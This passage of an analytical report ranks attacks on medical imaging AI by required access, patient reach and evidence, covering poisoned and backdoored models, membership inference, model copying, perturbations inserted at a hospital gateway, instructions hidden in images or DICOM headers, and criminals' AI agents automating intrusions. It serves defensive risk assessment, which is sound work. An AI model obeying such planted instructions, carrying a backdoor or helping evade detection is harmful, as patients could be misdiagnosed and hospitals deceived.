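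| Foundation model such as a version of MedCLIP | Someone at the supplier adds 1,000 to 2,000 samples | More than a year |

The other five scenarios concern clinical language models, operating room schedules, fake patients who mislead AI note-takers, organ allocation and triage in a crisis. The longest estimate, three to five years, is for organ allocation. All the time estimates are expert judgements, and none of the scenarios describes a real incident. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three.

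Unlike in the experiments, the trigger in the pneumonia scenario is the patient's demographic group, so the attacker wouldn't need to touch any scan after training. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) lends this some support, citing evidence that models can predict a patient's self-reported race from images. It also cites evidence that X-ray classifiers already miss more disease in female, young, Black and low-income patients, so a hospital could mistake sabotage for ordinary bias. But Tamang and *BadNets* tested only visible marks, and a model might not learn a demographic trigger as easily as a white square.

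Abtahi and colleagues also expect a few hundred poisoned images to escape statistical checks. In Tamang's tests, a program that looked for unusual groups in the network's internal activity found at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays. It found none of the poisoned images in a set of everyday photographs, 10% of which were poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. This is probably because the poisoned images made up half of their new category, and the program flagged only groups that made up 35% or less. Neither result shows what would happen with 250 subtle changes among a million X-rays.

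### Finding out whose scans trained a model

Some attacks extract information from a model without changing it. In membership inference, someone who already has a patient's scan tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The answer may be harmless if the training images came from the general population, but if they all came from cancer patients, learning that the scan was among them reveals that the patient had cancer.

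The attack works because models are often slightly more confident about images they trained on. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the standard method dates from 2017. The attacker trains his own models and learns how their confidence differs between images inside and outside their training data. Small hospital datasets increase the risk because models memorize more of them.

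Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a *Nature* paper from June 2026, measured this risk for individual patients. They used seven datasets, five of them made up of images, and trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients in each. For every record, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²))

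The means μ and standard deviations σ describe the models' confidence in the correct answer, on the same scale as the score s in the earlier example. The subscript 1 stands for models trained on the record and 0 for those that weren't. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident than one that wasn't, so 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.

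Suppose the average score for a mammogram is 3 (95% confidence) when the model was trained on it and 1 (73%) when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in both cases. The AUC would be about 0.98, and the attacker would rarely be wrong. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.0, the AUC would be only 0.54.

Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but they were nearly perfect for some patients. Larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin photographs, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for none of the patients with the smallest network, but for one in ten with a much larger one.

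Some groups were also at greater risk than others. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% as in the whole dataset, although the models had learned only to judge breast density. In emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable. Knolle and colleagues attribute such differences at least partly to group size, because a model tends to memorize unusual cases.

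The near-perfect scores required hundreds of models, which few attackers would train. In a more realistic test, the team attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison, and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Even these scores may overstate the attack's success, because the images inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals. Federated learning would not help against this attack, which needs only the finished model's outputs.

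### Copying a model to prepare an evasion attack

In model extraction, the attacker submits many images to a model, records its answers and trains a copy on them. A rival company might do this to avoid the cost of developing its own product.

The attacker can also use the copy as a surrogate for evasion, because he can calculate its gradients. He can run PGD on it, discard the perturbations that fail and send only the most promising one to the hospital's model. The hospital would see none of those failures, whereas a single-pixel search tests every attempt on the hospital's own model.

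The attack's success depends on how closely the copy resembles the target model, as it did with the surrogates that Bortsova and colleagues tested, which learned from the dataset's own labels. Attacks might transfer better from a copy trained on the target's answers, because it also learns the target's mistakes. But training that copy takes many queries, which a hospital that keeps logs could notice.

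## How much access does an attacker need, and how many patients can one attack reach?

A rival company can copy a diagnostic model with little more than a customer's account. An attacker who wants to replace the model with a corrupted one has to get into the company that makes it, but can then reach every hospital that installs the update. Attacks that require more access often reach more patients, so a ranking based on only one of these factors will be misleading.

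### A scale for required access

Analysts can't rank attacks by required access until they agree on its steps. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker's identity, knowledge and abilities separately, and four steps for each are enough to tell the main attacks apart:

| Step | Knowledge of the model | What the attacker can change | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the product is for | Nothing; he can only submit ordinary images | A stranger with no dealings with the hospital |
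| 1 | Its answers to many queries | His own images | A patient, customer or outside clinic that submits images in the normal way |
| 2 | Parts of its design, such as the architecture | Other people's images or results, or part of the training data | A clinician or other employee, or an intruder on the hospital network |
| 3 | Its parameters | The model or the training process | Hospital IT staff, the vendor, or researchers whose data or models the vendor uses |

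In NIST's terms, an attack is black-box if it needs knowledge at step 0 or 1, grey-box at step 2 and white-box at step 3. Its overall grade is the highest of its grades for the three kinds of access, because an attacker who lacks one kind can't make up for it with more of another.

| Attack | Knowledge | Change | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
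| Finding out whether a scan was in the training data | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing an instruction into one's own image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perturbing one's own image, using a surrogate | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Faking a tumour in another patient's scan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poisoning part of the training data | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adding a universal perturbation at a gateway | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Perturbing another patient's image with PGD | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
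| Sending a corrupted update in federated learning | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Corrupting the vendor's model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *For comparison:* changing the model's result in transit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Federated learning gets a 3 for knowledge, but the attacker doesn't have to steal that knowledge, because the server sends the current parameters to every participating hospital. Poisoning gets a 2 for change, but if it plants a backdoor with a visible trigger, the attacker must also get the trigger into the patient's image later.

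The grades show what an attack needs, and some of those needs are easy to meet. Anyone can download the parameters of a public model such as MedCLIP. Mirsky's team went from step 0 to step 2 in position by hiding a small computer next to a CT scanner, which took 30 seconds to install. A 3 for knowledge may therefore be easier to reach than a 2 for position, so analysts should keep the separate grades beside the overall one.

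### Who has the access already

An employee starts at step 2, while a stranger has to break in. Chang and colleagues' survey of 106 US healthcare workers, in the December 2026 version of their paper, is an attempt to find out who could do what. Respondents rated how feasible it would be for each type of person to gain certain abilities "on their own", from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). These are the averages:

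| | Alter the model's inputs | Alter training data | Reach the model's parameters or architecture | Obtain the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.40 | 2.19 | 1.96 | 4.93 |
| Healthcare practitioner | 4.58 | 4.78 | 3.25 | 5.65 |
| Cloud provider | 4.53 | 4.92 | 4.69 | 4.75 |
| Healthcare organization, such as an insurer | 4.01 | 4.16 | 3.59 | 5.02 |
| Healthcare researcher | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 5.13 |
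| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.52 | 4.44 |
| Cybercriminal | 5.18 | 5.14 | 4.94 | 5.32 |

The clearest result is that patients scored well below everyone else. For altering inputs, practitioners scored 2.18 points above patients, while cybercriminals scored only 0.60 above practitioners. The smaller differences, such as the 0.05 between practitioners and cloud providers, are probably not meaningful.

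Respondents thought cybercriminals were more able than cloud providers to reach the model's parameters, even though a cloud company that runs the model already has the parameters on its own machines. This suggests that respondents were partly rating how dangerous each group seemed.

Few of the respondents would have known how a hospital's systems are set up. Only one (0.9%) was an IT administrator, while 24.5% were nurses, 15.1% were pharmacists, 15.1% were managers and 12.3% were physicians.

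The question's phrase "on their own" rules out a patient who bribes a technologist, although Chang and colleagues point out that attackers can work together. The 2.40 is surely too low for a patient who photographs a mole at home and uploads the picture, because that patient completely controls the model's input.

### What attackers might want

Fraud is the best-documented motive in medicine generally. Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that cost $1.6 billion. Finlayson and colleagues describe a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Both cases show that people with legitimate access to patients and their images will abuse it for money, though neither involved fooling a model. Patients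 have smaller motives, such as getting sick leave through a false positive or hiding a stigmatized disease through a false negative.

A drug company that altered the scans in its own clinical trial would have more to gain. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. Chang and colleagues think insurers may have the strongest financial incentive, but insurers usually have little access to the models and would need an accomplice.

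Outside criminals usually want to extort money. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, a report on a session at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo describes a hypothetical new form of extortion. The attacker says he has corrupted a small part of the hospital's data, rather than locked it, and offers to sell a list of what is still genuine. The attack would take little effort because proving one or two forgeries would be enough to make the hospital doubt its whole archive.

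Sabotage could mean harming one particular person. Former US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly had his pacemaker's wireless function switched off for fear of such an attack. A company might instead want to make a competitor's product look unreliable, or to steal its model.

Attackers with these motives need different kinds of attack. A fraudster submits his own images and wants the changes to go unnoticed for years, so a small perturbation suits him. An extortionist has to tell the victim what he has done, and gains nothing from an error that stays hidden.

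### Isn't there an easier way to do harm?

Many security specialists doubt that an intruder would bother with the model at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. To change an image on its way to the model, an attacker must already control a computer or account inside the hospital.
2. From there he can also change the report or stop the service.
3. That takes less skill, because he needs to know nothing about the model.
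4. Attackers take the easiest route to what they want.

If all of this is true, the model is not the weak point, and a hospital should spend its money on ordinary network security.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of this argument using a published attack on a hospital model that looks for staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests for other records so that the improper one looks normal. All of the extra requests escaped notice when the attacker knew every request that staff had made that week, but only 25% did when the attacker knew 30% of the staff's requests.

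Thirty percent of a week's log was 24,749 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would witness about 140 requests. The doctor would need someone in IT to supply the rest and to provide access to the model. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a person with that much access could bypass the model entirely.

The record of real attacks also favours the sceptics. Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (2026) reports a count that the Health Management Academy compiled from news stories and announcements. The count works out to roughly one disruption a month and is probably too low, since hospitals don't announce every incident. DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) describes an outage that disrupted records, imaging transfers and the routing of emergency patients.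 The hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was the cause, but whatever the cause, nobody had to fool a model to disrupt the imaging transfers.

Attackers who try to get past a model often use crude methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a system that detects fraudulent web pages. The few evasive pages the study found relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none used a published adversarial attack.

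Defenders of the research on model attacks have several replies, and some are much better than others.

Perturbing an image can be stealthier than altering a report. An altered report conflicts with the model's log, which still shows the right answer. A perturbed image leaves the log and the report in agreement, so an audit that compares them finds no discrepancy. This doesn't help against a radiologist, who sees the same pneumonia in both cases. Stealth is unnecessary for an intruder who only wants to cause disruption, and the advantage is greatest for borderline images, where experts disagree anyway, and for faked tumours, which also deceive the radiologist.

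If software signs off normal mammograms with no human reader, a perturbation that hides a cancer will probably succeed, which makes the attack more harmful. But changing the model's answer in transit would work just as well and still be easier. The attacker has a reason to perturb the image only where the hospital protects the answer better than the image, for example with a digital signature on the result.

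*Attackers outside the hospital.* A dermatologist who sends photographs to an insurer's model has full control of the pictures, but he has no account on the insurer's network, so he can't change the model's answer or the insurer's records. The first premise is false for him. Fooling the model with an altered photograph may be the easiest fraud left, because the insurer can check whether a substituted photograph shows the right patient.

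In a precedent from outside medicine, described by Eykholt and colleagues, two fraudsters in China attacked a tax system's facial recognition in 2018. They animated high-definition photographs of real people with a deepfake app and fed the results to the model through a phone modified to bypass its camera. The false identities let a shell company issue fake tax invoices. The fraudsters used trial and error rather than a calculated perturbation, but they attacked the model because it was the part they could reach.

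The medical version still depends on insurers paying according to a model's answer, as Finlayson and colleagues forecast.

*Attacks before installation.* Someone who poisons a public dataset never enters the hospital, so the objection doesn't apply to him either. It applies better to a vendor's employee, who could hide ordinary malicious code in an update. But he might still prefer a backdoor, because it consists only of numbers in the model's parameters and a scan for malicious code would probably miss it.

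The objection therefore holds for the case that researchers study most, an intruder who perturbs other people's images inside a hospital. For an attacker who wants money or disruption, that attack should rank below ransomware. But the objection should not lower the ranking of fraud by people who submit their own images, or of corruption of the model at its source.

### How to measure reach

Scalability has three parts: what each further patient costs the attacker, how many sites the attack reaches, and how long it lasts before someone discovers it. The last two go into a simple estimate of the number of patients affected:

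N = h × d × t × p

Here h is the number of hospitals, d the number of patients with the disease whom the attacker targets at each hospital per day, t the number of days before discovery, and p the share of those patients whose disease the model misses because of the attack. The attacker's time per patient is the preparation time divided by N, plus any time that each patient requires.

Suppose a pneumonia model reads 200 chest X-rays a day at each hospital, and ten of them show pneumonia. Three attackers want it to miss the disease. One breaks into a hospital and searches for a new perturbation for each patient. Another breaks into the same hospital and installs a program at the gateway that adds one universal perturbation to every X-ray. The third gets into the vendor and changes the model itself, which 100 hospitals use, so that it misses one pneumonia in 20. All the figures below are invented,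 except those that follow from the others:

| | Image by image | Universal perturbation at a gateway | Corrupted vendor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals (h) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Patients targeted per hospital per day (d) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Days before discovery (t) | 5 | 30 | 180 |
| Share missed because of the attack (p) | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Patients whose pneumonia the model misses (N) | 4.5 | 150 | 9,000 |
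| Preparation, in eight-hour working days | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Preparation per patient | 2.2 days | 32 minutes | 11 minutes |

The attack on the vendor takes 20 times as much preparation as either of the others, but it takes the least preparation per patient if it stays hidden long enough. It affects 50 patients a day, so it has to stay hidden for 60 days before its preparation per patient falls below that of the gateway attack.

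The attack on single images also requires new queries for each patient. The single-pixel search that Tsai and colleagues tested can take about 10,000 queries per image. At ten queries a second, this takes a tolerable 17 minutes, but the model would receive 10,200 X-rays that day instead of 200. Other searches need far fewer queries. One that alters square blocks of the image took 63 on average in Eykholt and colleagues' tests on small everyday photographs.

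Even 63 queries can expose an attacker, because they are nearly identical. Eykholt and colleagues ran that search 100 times against each of three programs that compared every new query with the last 50. Each program caught between 66 and 83 of the attempts. An attacker who put enough harmless images between the suspicious ones to fill the program's memory succeeded nearly every time, but had to guess the memory's length and pay for the extra queries.

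At the gateway, altering each X-ray takes almost no extra work, since the program only adds the same numbers to every image. Using the same change every time lowers the success rate and gives an investigator a pattern to look for.

Discovery time is the hardest part to estimate, and the attacker partly controls it. If an intruder at the gateway spoiled half of all pneumonia cases, the model's daily count of positives would fall sharply, and a hospital that watched the count might notice within a week. If he spoiled one in 20 and went undetected for a year, he would reach about 180 patients, more than the 150 in the table. The 180-day discovery time for the vendor model matches the low end of what Abtahi and colleagues guessed for a poisoned pneumonia model.

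Limited monitoring suggests that hospitals could be slow to discover an attack. Geller (2026) reported in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* that healthcare security teams are stretched too thin to watch all the new technology. The harm can also continue after discovery. Cuocolo argued that a hospital can patch ordinary software but must retrain and revalidate a poisoned model, at roughly ten times the cost.

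### When reach doesn't follow access

Of the three attackers, those closer to the source of the model seem to reach more patients, but the access they need is harder to get. There are important exceptions.

A vendor's employee could install a backdoor with a visible trigger in 100 hospitals at once, but it does nothing until someone puts the trigger into an image. If the employee can do that at only one hospital, then h, the number of hospitals the attack reaches, is 1. The attack then requires the most demanding access on the scale but reaches no further than a local attack. A demographic trigger, if it worked, would avoid this problem because nobody would have to alter the images.

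Shared systems, by contrast, can let an attacker with little access reach many patients. In March 2021 an employee of Ireland's health service clicked on a malicious email. Eight weeks later ransomware struck all 54 of the country's acute hospitals, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The criminals did not need privileged access at a software company because the hospitals were connected to one another. A universal perturbation could spread in the same way if many hospitals sent their scans through one supplier's gateway. In the worked example, a gateway shared by 20 hospitals would raise the number of patients from 150 to 3,000 with no extra preparation.

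The universal patch on a camera lens, by contrast, requires only a surrogate model and the attacker's own camera. Attacking each further patient takes no extra effort, but the patch reaches only patients photographed with that camera.

### What automated intrusion changes

In the worked example, most of the cost of attacking a hospital is the ten days it takes to break in. AI agents are making that part faster. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, warns that criminals have used them since at least October against organizations in several critical sectors. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the term.)

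The agents take over the work of an attack, from scouting a network to stealing its data. They quickly revise failed requests, use passwords as soon as they find them, and combine minor configuration errors to gain administrator control. That last ability matters for hospitals, which tend to have many small weaknesses that no one thought worth fixing.

People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Hacker News. Many of the attacks use ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences that appeared in July 2026. GitHub no longer hosted it after 8 October, but a search of web data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The FBI did not name victims or give the number of incidents,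 so its notice doesn't show how often hospitals are targeted. Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, however, reports that hackers, with growing help from AI, attack healthcare more than any other sector.

If an agent cut the break-in from ten days to one, the gateway attack would take 3.2 minutes per patient instead of 32. It would then take less time than corrupting the vendor's model, which takes 11 minutes per patient, unless agents made the vendor equally easy to break into. The attacker could also repeat the gateway attack at 20 hospitals in 20 days, reaching 3,000 patients.

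However, working faster can make the attacker easier to detect. The FBI lists rapid bursts of traffic among the signs of an ARTEX attack. If that traffic led a hospital to discover the intruder after three days instead of 30, he would reach only 15 patients there, and the attack would again take 32 minutes per patient.

Automation also strengthens the sceptics' argument in one respect. An agent that gets into a hospital's network makes ransomware and data theft easier too, and these need no further work on a model. On the access scale, agents mainly help with position. They don't supply a model's parameters unless the file containing them is among the data they steal.

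Hospitals are giving AI agents access to their internal networks. *Bots in charge* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey in which 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey came from Imprivata, which sells security products and so had an interest in an alarming result. An agent that reads incoming scans and documents acts with the privileges of the employee who runs it. If an outside clinic sends a scan with an instruction hidden in its DICOM header and the agent follows it, someone at step 1 of the access scale has done what normally takes an employee or an intruder at step 2.

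## What counts as evidence that an attack works?

An analyst can grade the access an attack requires, or estimate how many patients it would reach, even if nobody has ever tried it. Prior demonstration, the third criterion, depends on what people have actually done. Six levels cover the range from an idea to a crime:

| Level | Name | What someone has shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Argument | How the attack would work, without a test |
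| 1 | Open model | Success on a model the researchers trained or downloaded |
| 2 | Closed model | Success on a model whose internals the researchers couldn't inspect |
| 3 | Diagnostic product | Success on software sold or authorized for diagnosis |
| 4 | Working hospital | Success on a live hospital network, with permission |
| 5 | Real incident | Use by a real attacker, with confirmation from the victim, a regulator or an independent investigator |

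Each successive level of evidence requires fewer assumptions about whether the attack would work in practice. Success on a closed model shows that the attack doesn't depend on stolen parameters. Testing a diagnostic product also accounts for any compression or resizing before the image reaches the model, which could spoil a carefully calculated perturbation. Testing in a working hospital adds firewalls, passwords and staff who might notice the attack.

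MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, uses a shorter scale in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort attacks by these grades when setting priorities.

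ATLAS covers every industry, so its grades can mislead a hospital. Two fraudsters used deepfakes to get past China's facial recognition in 2018. That would make evasion "realized" by MITRE's definition, but it is little evidence that evasion works against AI that reads chest X-rays. ATLAS also uses "feasible" both for attacks tested on a model the researchers built and for attacks tested on one they couldn't inspect.

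### Where each attack stands

| Attack | Highest level found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of a single image | Closed model | Ghosh and colleagues, on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Universal perturbation | Open model | Wang and colleagues, on pathology models |
| Visible patch | Open model | Finlayson and colleagues |
| Faked or erased tumour | Open model for the misdiagnosis, working hospital for the interception | Mirsky and colleagues |
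| Instruction written in the image | Closed model | Clusmann and colleagues, on GPT-4o and others |
| Instruction hidden in DICOM metadata | Argument | Clusmann and colleagues, who suggested it |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Open model | Tamang |
| Finding out whose scans trained a model | Open model | Knolle and colleagues |
| Copying a model through queries | Commercial product, but outside medicine | Eykholt and colleagues, on a spam filter |

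Gemini is a commercial product, but Google doesn't sell it as a diagnostic device, so success against it counts only as success on a closed model. The evidence for that success is a little better than a language model's scores alone, because three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, also rated a sample of Ghosh and colleagues' images and scored the attack above two earlier ones.

Bortsova and colleagues' transfer attacks belong at the open-model level because the researchers trained both the target and the model used to craft the attacks, and decided how similar to make them. This is true even though the attacker in their scenario couldn't query the target.

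Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans in a real hospital, but they tested the forgeries separately on public scans. An attack that needs both interception and forgery is only as well demonstrated as the weaker of the two. Elnawawy and colleagues concluded that 16 of 20 authorized devices were vulnerable, but they didn't attack any of them, so by the same standard their conclusion is an argument about those products rather than a demonstration.

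Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its spam filter's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers at another company sent it many emails, trained a copy of the filter on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that the filter would miss. A diagnostic product that reports its confidence to customers would give an attacker the same kind of scores, and public datasets would supply the scans.

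**None of these attacks has been fully demonstrated on a diagnostic product.** A search of papers published since 2025 found no attacks on a cleared imaging product. Pal and colleagues call malicious use of their diffusion attack theoretical, and leave it to future work to test whether the attack transfers to other hospitals, scanners and independently trained models.

### The search for a real incident

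Web and news searches up to December 2026 found no confirmed adversarial attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use. They did not include direct searches of the databases of the FDA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA or the British medicines regulator MHRA, so they could have missed an incident recorded only there.

One anonymous web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, claims that such an attack took place at an unnamed NHS trust in the East of England. It describes an intruder who used a stolen account to reach the software that passes chest X-rays to an AI model. Over six weeks, he supposedly added one universal perturbation, which changed each pixel by at most four shades, to 340 to 400 images. According to the page, the attack was confirmed in May 2026 and the trust told three public bodies.

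The story is technically plausible, since it closely resembles the gateway attack in the earlier worked example. But the page names neither the trust nor the vendor, and the searches found no supporting statement from any trust, regulator or news outlet. The account of how the attack was noticed is also hard to believe. The perturbation was supposedly designed to make the model confidently report no disease, which would push its scores towards zero, yet the vendor supposedly noticed the attack because scores had drifted towards the middle. A ranking should keep universal perturbations at the open-model level unless a regulator confirms the story, which would move them to the level of a real incident.

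Incident databases need similar care because some mix experiments with real-world incidents. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has an entry titled *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which classifies a study of membership inference as an incident. The entry's AI-written explanation is that the attacks succeeded and the harm was therefore real. The attackers were researchers testing the models, so the entry is evidence of a vulnerability. Another entry, *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), also records a study.

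News coverage can also blur the difference between an experiment and a real break-in. Health Imaging's *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists* is about an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues altered mammograms and gave them to their own model, without breaking into any system.

### What attackers have done instead

Healthcare has a long record of ransomware and data theft. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organizations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. In the European Union, healthcare providers had at least 289 cybersecurity incidents in 2024. Ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care.

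These figures cover healthcare as a whole. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments. He also says such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but that is hard to establish without data. Radiology departments suffer when a whole hospital loses its network, but nobody seems to have counted how often criminals target them specifically.

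Radiology also has security problems that don't amount to attacks on a model:

- The FDA recalled the PACS program IntelePACS over a security flaw, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*. A recall shows that a weakness exists, and doesn't by itself show that anyone exploited it.
- Weill Cornell Medicine discovered in September 2026 that someone had improperly used patients' information in radiology AI research, as Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reported. That was a real breach of privacy, but nobody tried to make a model fail.

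Conference talks and articles often put the two kinds of threat side by side. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* opens with a phishing email that forced a public health service back to pen and paper for months. It then describes an instruction hidden in a CT image to make the model report a diseased organ as healthy. The email disrupted real hospitals, whereas the hidden instruction comes from an experiment by Clusmann and colleagues.

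### Researchers study what they can reach

The number of papers on an attack is not a reliable sign of how likely it is. Chang and colleagues collected 109 studies from about ten years of security, AI and medical publications. Roughly 43 of the studies dealt with evasion, and only about eight dealt with attacks on a model's availability, such as slowing it down or ruining its overall performance. Diagnostic imaging accounted for 36% of the studies, while models that predict a patient's risk of disease accounted for only 2%.

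The order is closer to the reverse among attacks on hospitals, since ransomware works by making systems unavailable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ransomware locks computers rather than attacking a model, and the specialists who study it publish elsewhere. But it shows that the number of papers on a type of attack is not a reliable measure of how often it happens.

Chang and colleagues' selection rule also shaped the count. They included a study only if it ran an attack or a defence on at least one healthcare dataset. The rule is sensible for a survey of experiments, but it excludes any investigation of a real break-in that had no such experiment. Researchers with a public collection of chest X-rays can meet the requirement in a few weeks, and the survey found that imaging researchers prefer certain kinds of image, including X-rays.

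For surgical robots, by contrast, Chang and colleagues found no earlier work that attacked the AI. They consider such attacks possible, but think researchers may have trouble getting access to the proprietary systems. Models that write reports are easier to study, and *No Evidence of Disease* has already investigated attacks on ones that describe chest CT scans. For a hospital, the lack of published attacks on surgical robots is therefore better evidence that researchers lack access to them than that they are safer.

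Peer review may add to the imbalance. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers expect a new defence to withstand almost any future attack, but let an attack paper assume that the intruder already has access to the model. Such papers skip the scouting and break-in that a criminal would have to manage first. Failed attacks are probably also published less often than successful ones, so published success rates may be too high.

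### Why silence is weak evidence

The lack of confirmed incidents could mean that nobody has attacked a diagnostic model, that hospitals haven't noticed the attacks, or that they noticed and didn't report them. Nobody tried to upload a scan to the decoy server DICOMHawk, which fits the first explanation. The second is plausible because a perturbed X-ray produces a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary error. Eykholt and colleagues also cite surveys in which people who build machine-learning systems were often unaware of adversarial attacks or unconcerned about them, and so unlikely to look for them.

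The evidence on reporting comes from ordinary data breaches. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 but referred only 409, or 14%, to the privacy regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). Some of the others may have been too minor to refer. Confirmation can also take years. Scroxton's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (2026) reported in June 2026 that another trust had just confirmed that its patients' data was stolen in a 2024 ransomware attack on a laboratory company.

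A simple formula shows how much the silence is worth. If there have been k attacks, hospitals discover a share d of them, and a share r of those discovered become public, the chance that the public has heard of none is

P = (1 − d × r)ᵏ

Suppose hospitals discover one attack in five, which is a guess, and make 14% of those public, as with the NHS referrals. Then the chance that any given attack becomes public, d × r, is 0.028. The chance that none has become public would be 75% after ten attacks, 24% after 50 and 6% after 100. On these assumptions, the lack of public reports makes hundreds of attacks unlikely but is consistent with a dozen.

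Ransomware is more likely to be noticed than an attack on a model because the criminals announce themselves to demand payment. If half of all ransomware attacks became public, the chance of hearing about none of ten would be 0.1%. Attacks on models are probably much rarer than ransomware, but a hospital that directly compares public reports of the two will overestimate the difference.

Databases of AI incidents don't solve the problem. Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) analysed 295 health-related AI incidents from 2012 to 2025, mostly from the United States and Britain, and concluded that many others go unreported.

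*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* offers a rare check on the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections. The paper divided the emergence of a risk into six phases and estimated which phase self-driving cars had reached, first from the database and then from the reports that California requires companies to file. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Misread X-rays are harder to notice than car crashes, so a public database would probably do no better at tracking them.

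### Should an untested attack rank low?

The case for giving a purely theoretical attack a low rank is that attacks often weaken as tests become more realistic. Ghosh and colleagues' attack, for example, worked much better on InternVL, which anyone can download, than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A theoretical attack hasn't been tested at all, so a hospital with money for one project has good reason to spend it on a threat it knows to be real.

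But this reasoning treats attacks that have been tried and failed the same as attacks nobody has tried. Failed attempts by several capable teams are evidence against an attack, but if nobody has tried it, perhaps because the product's maker doesn't give researchers access, there is no evidence either way. Chang and colleagues make a related distinction in their table of the literature, using one symbol for attacks that look feasible but that no one has carried out and another for cases where they have too little information to judge.

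An untried attack should therefore get an uncertain rank rather than a low one. If it could also do severe harm, it may be sensible to pay for a test. With the vendor's permission, a security team could attack a copy of the product for far less than the cost of a new defence. The result could move the attack several levels in a few weeks, or give the hospital a reason to stop worrying about it.

### How fast an attack can move up

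With public tools, criminals sometimes put an attack idea into practice within months. ARTEX, the open-source program used in many of the intrusions described in the FBI's December warning, appeared in July 2026, and criminals were using AI agents in such attacks by October at the latest.

Other attacks have remained research demonstrations for years. Finlayson and colleagues fooled medical classifiers with PGD in 2018, and anyone can run PGD from a free library maintained by IBM, but there is still no confirmed case of its use against a patient's scan. In 2019 researchers showed that malware could alter DICOM files. According to Radiology Business' *How secure is your imaging AI implementation?*, researchers writing a later review knew of no real attack of that kind.

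The difference is probably because ARTEX speeds up something criminals already did for money. A PGD library calculates the perturbation but doesn't supply access to the image or a way to profit from the wrong diagnosis. To predict which attack will move next, an analyst can ask what attackers still lack and whether a new tool provides it.

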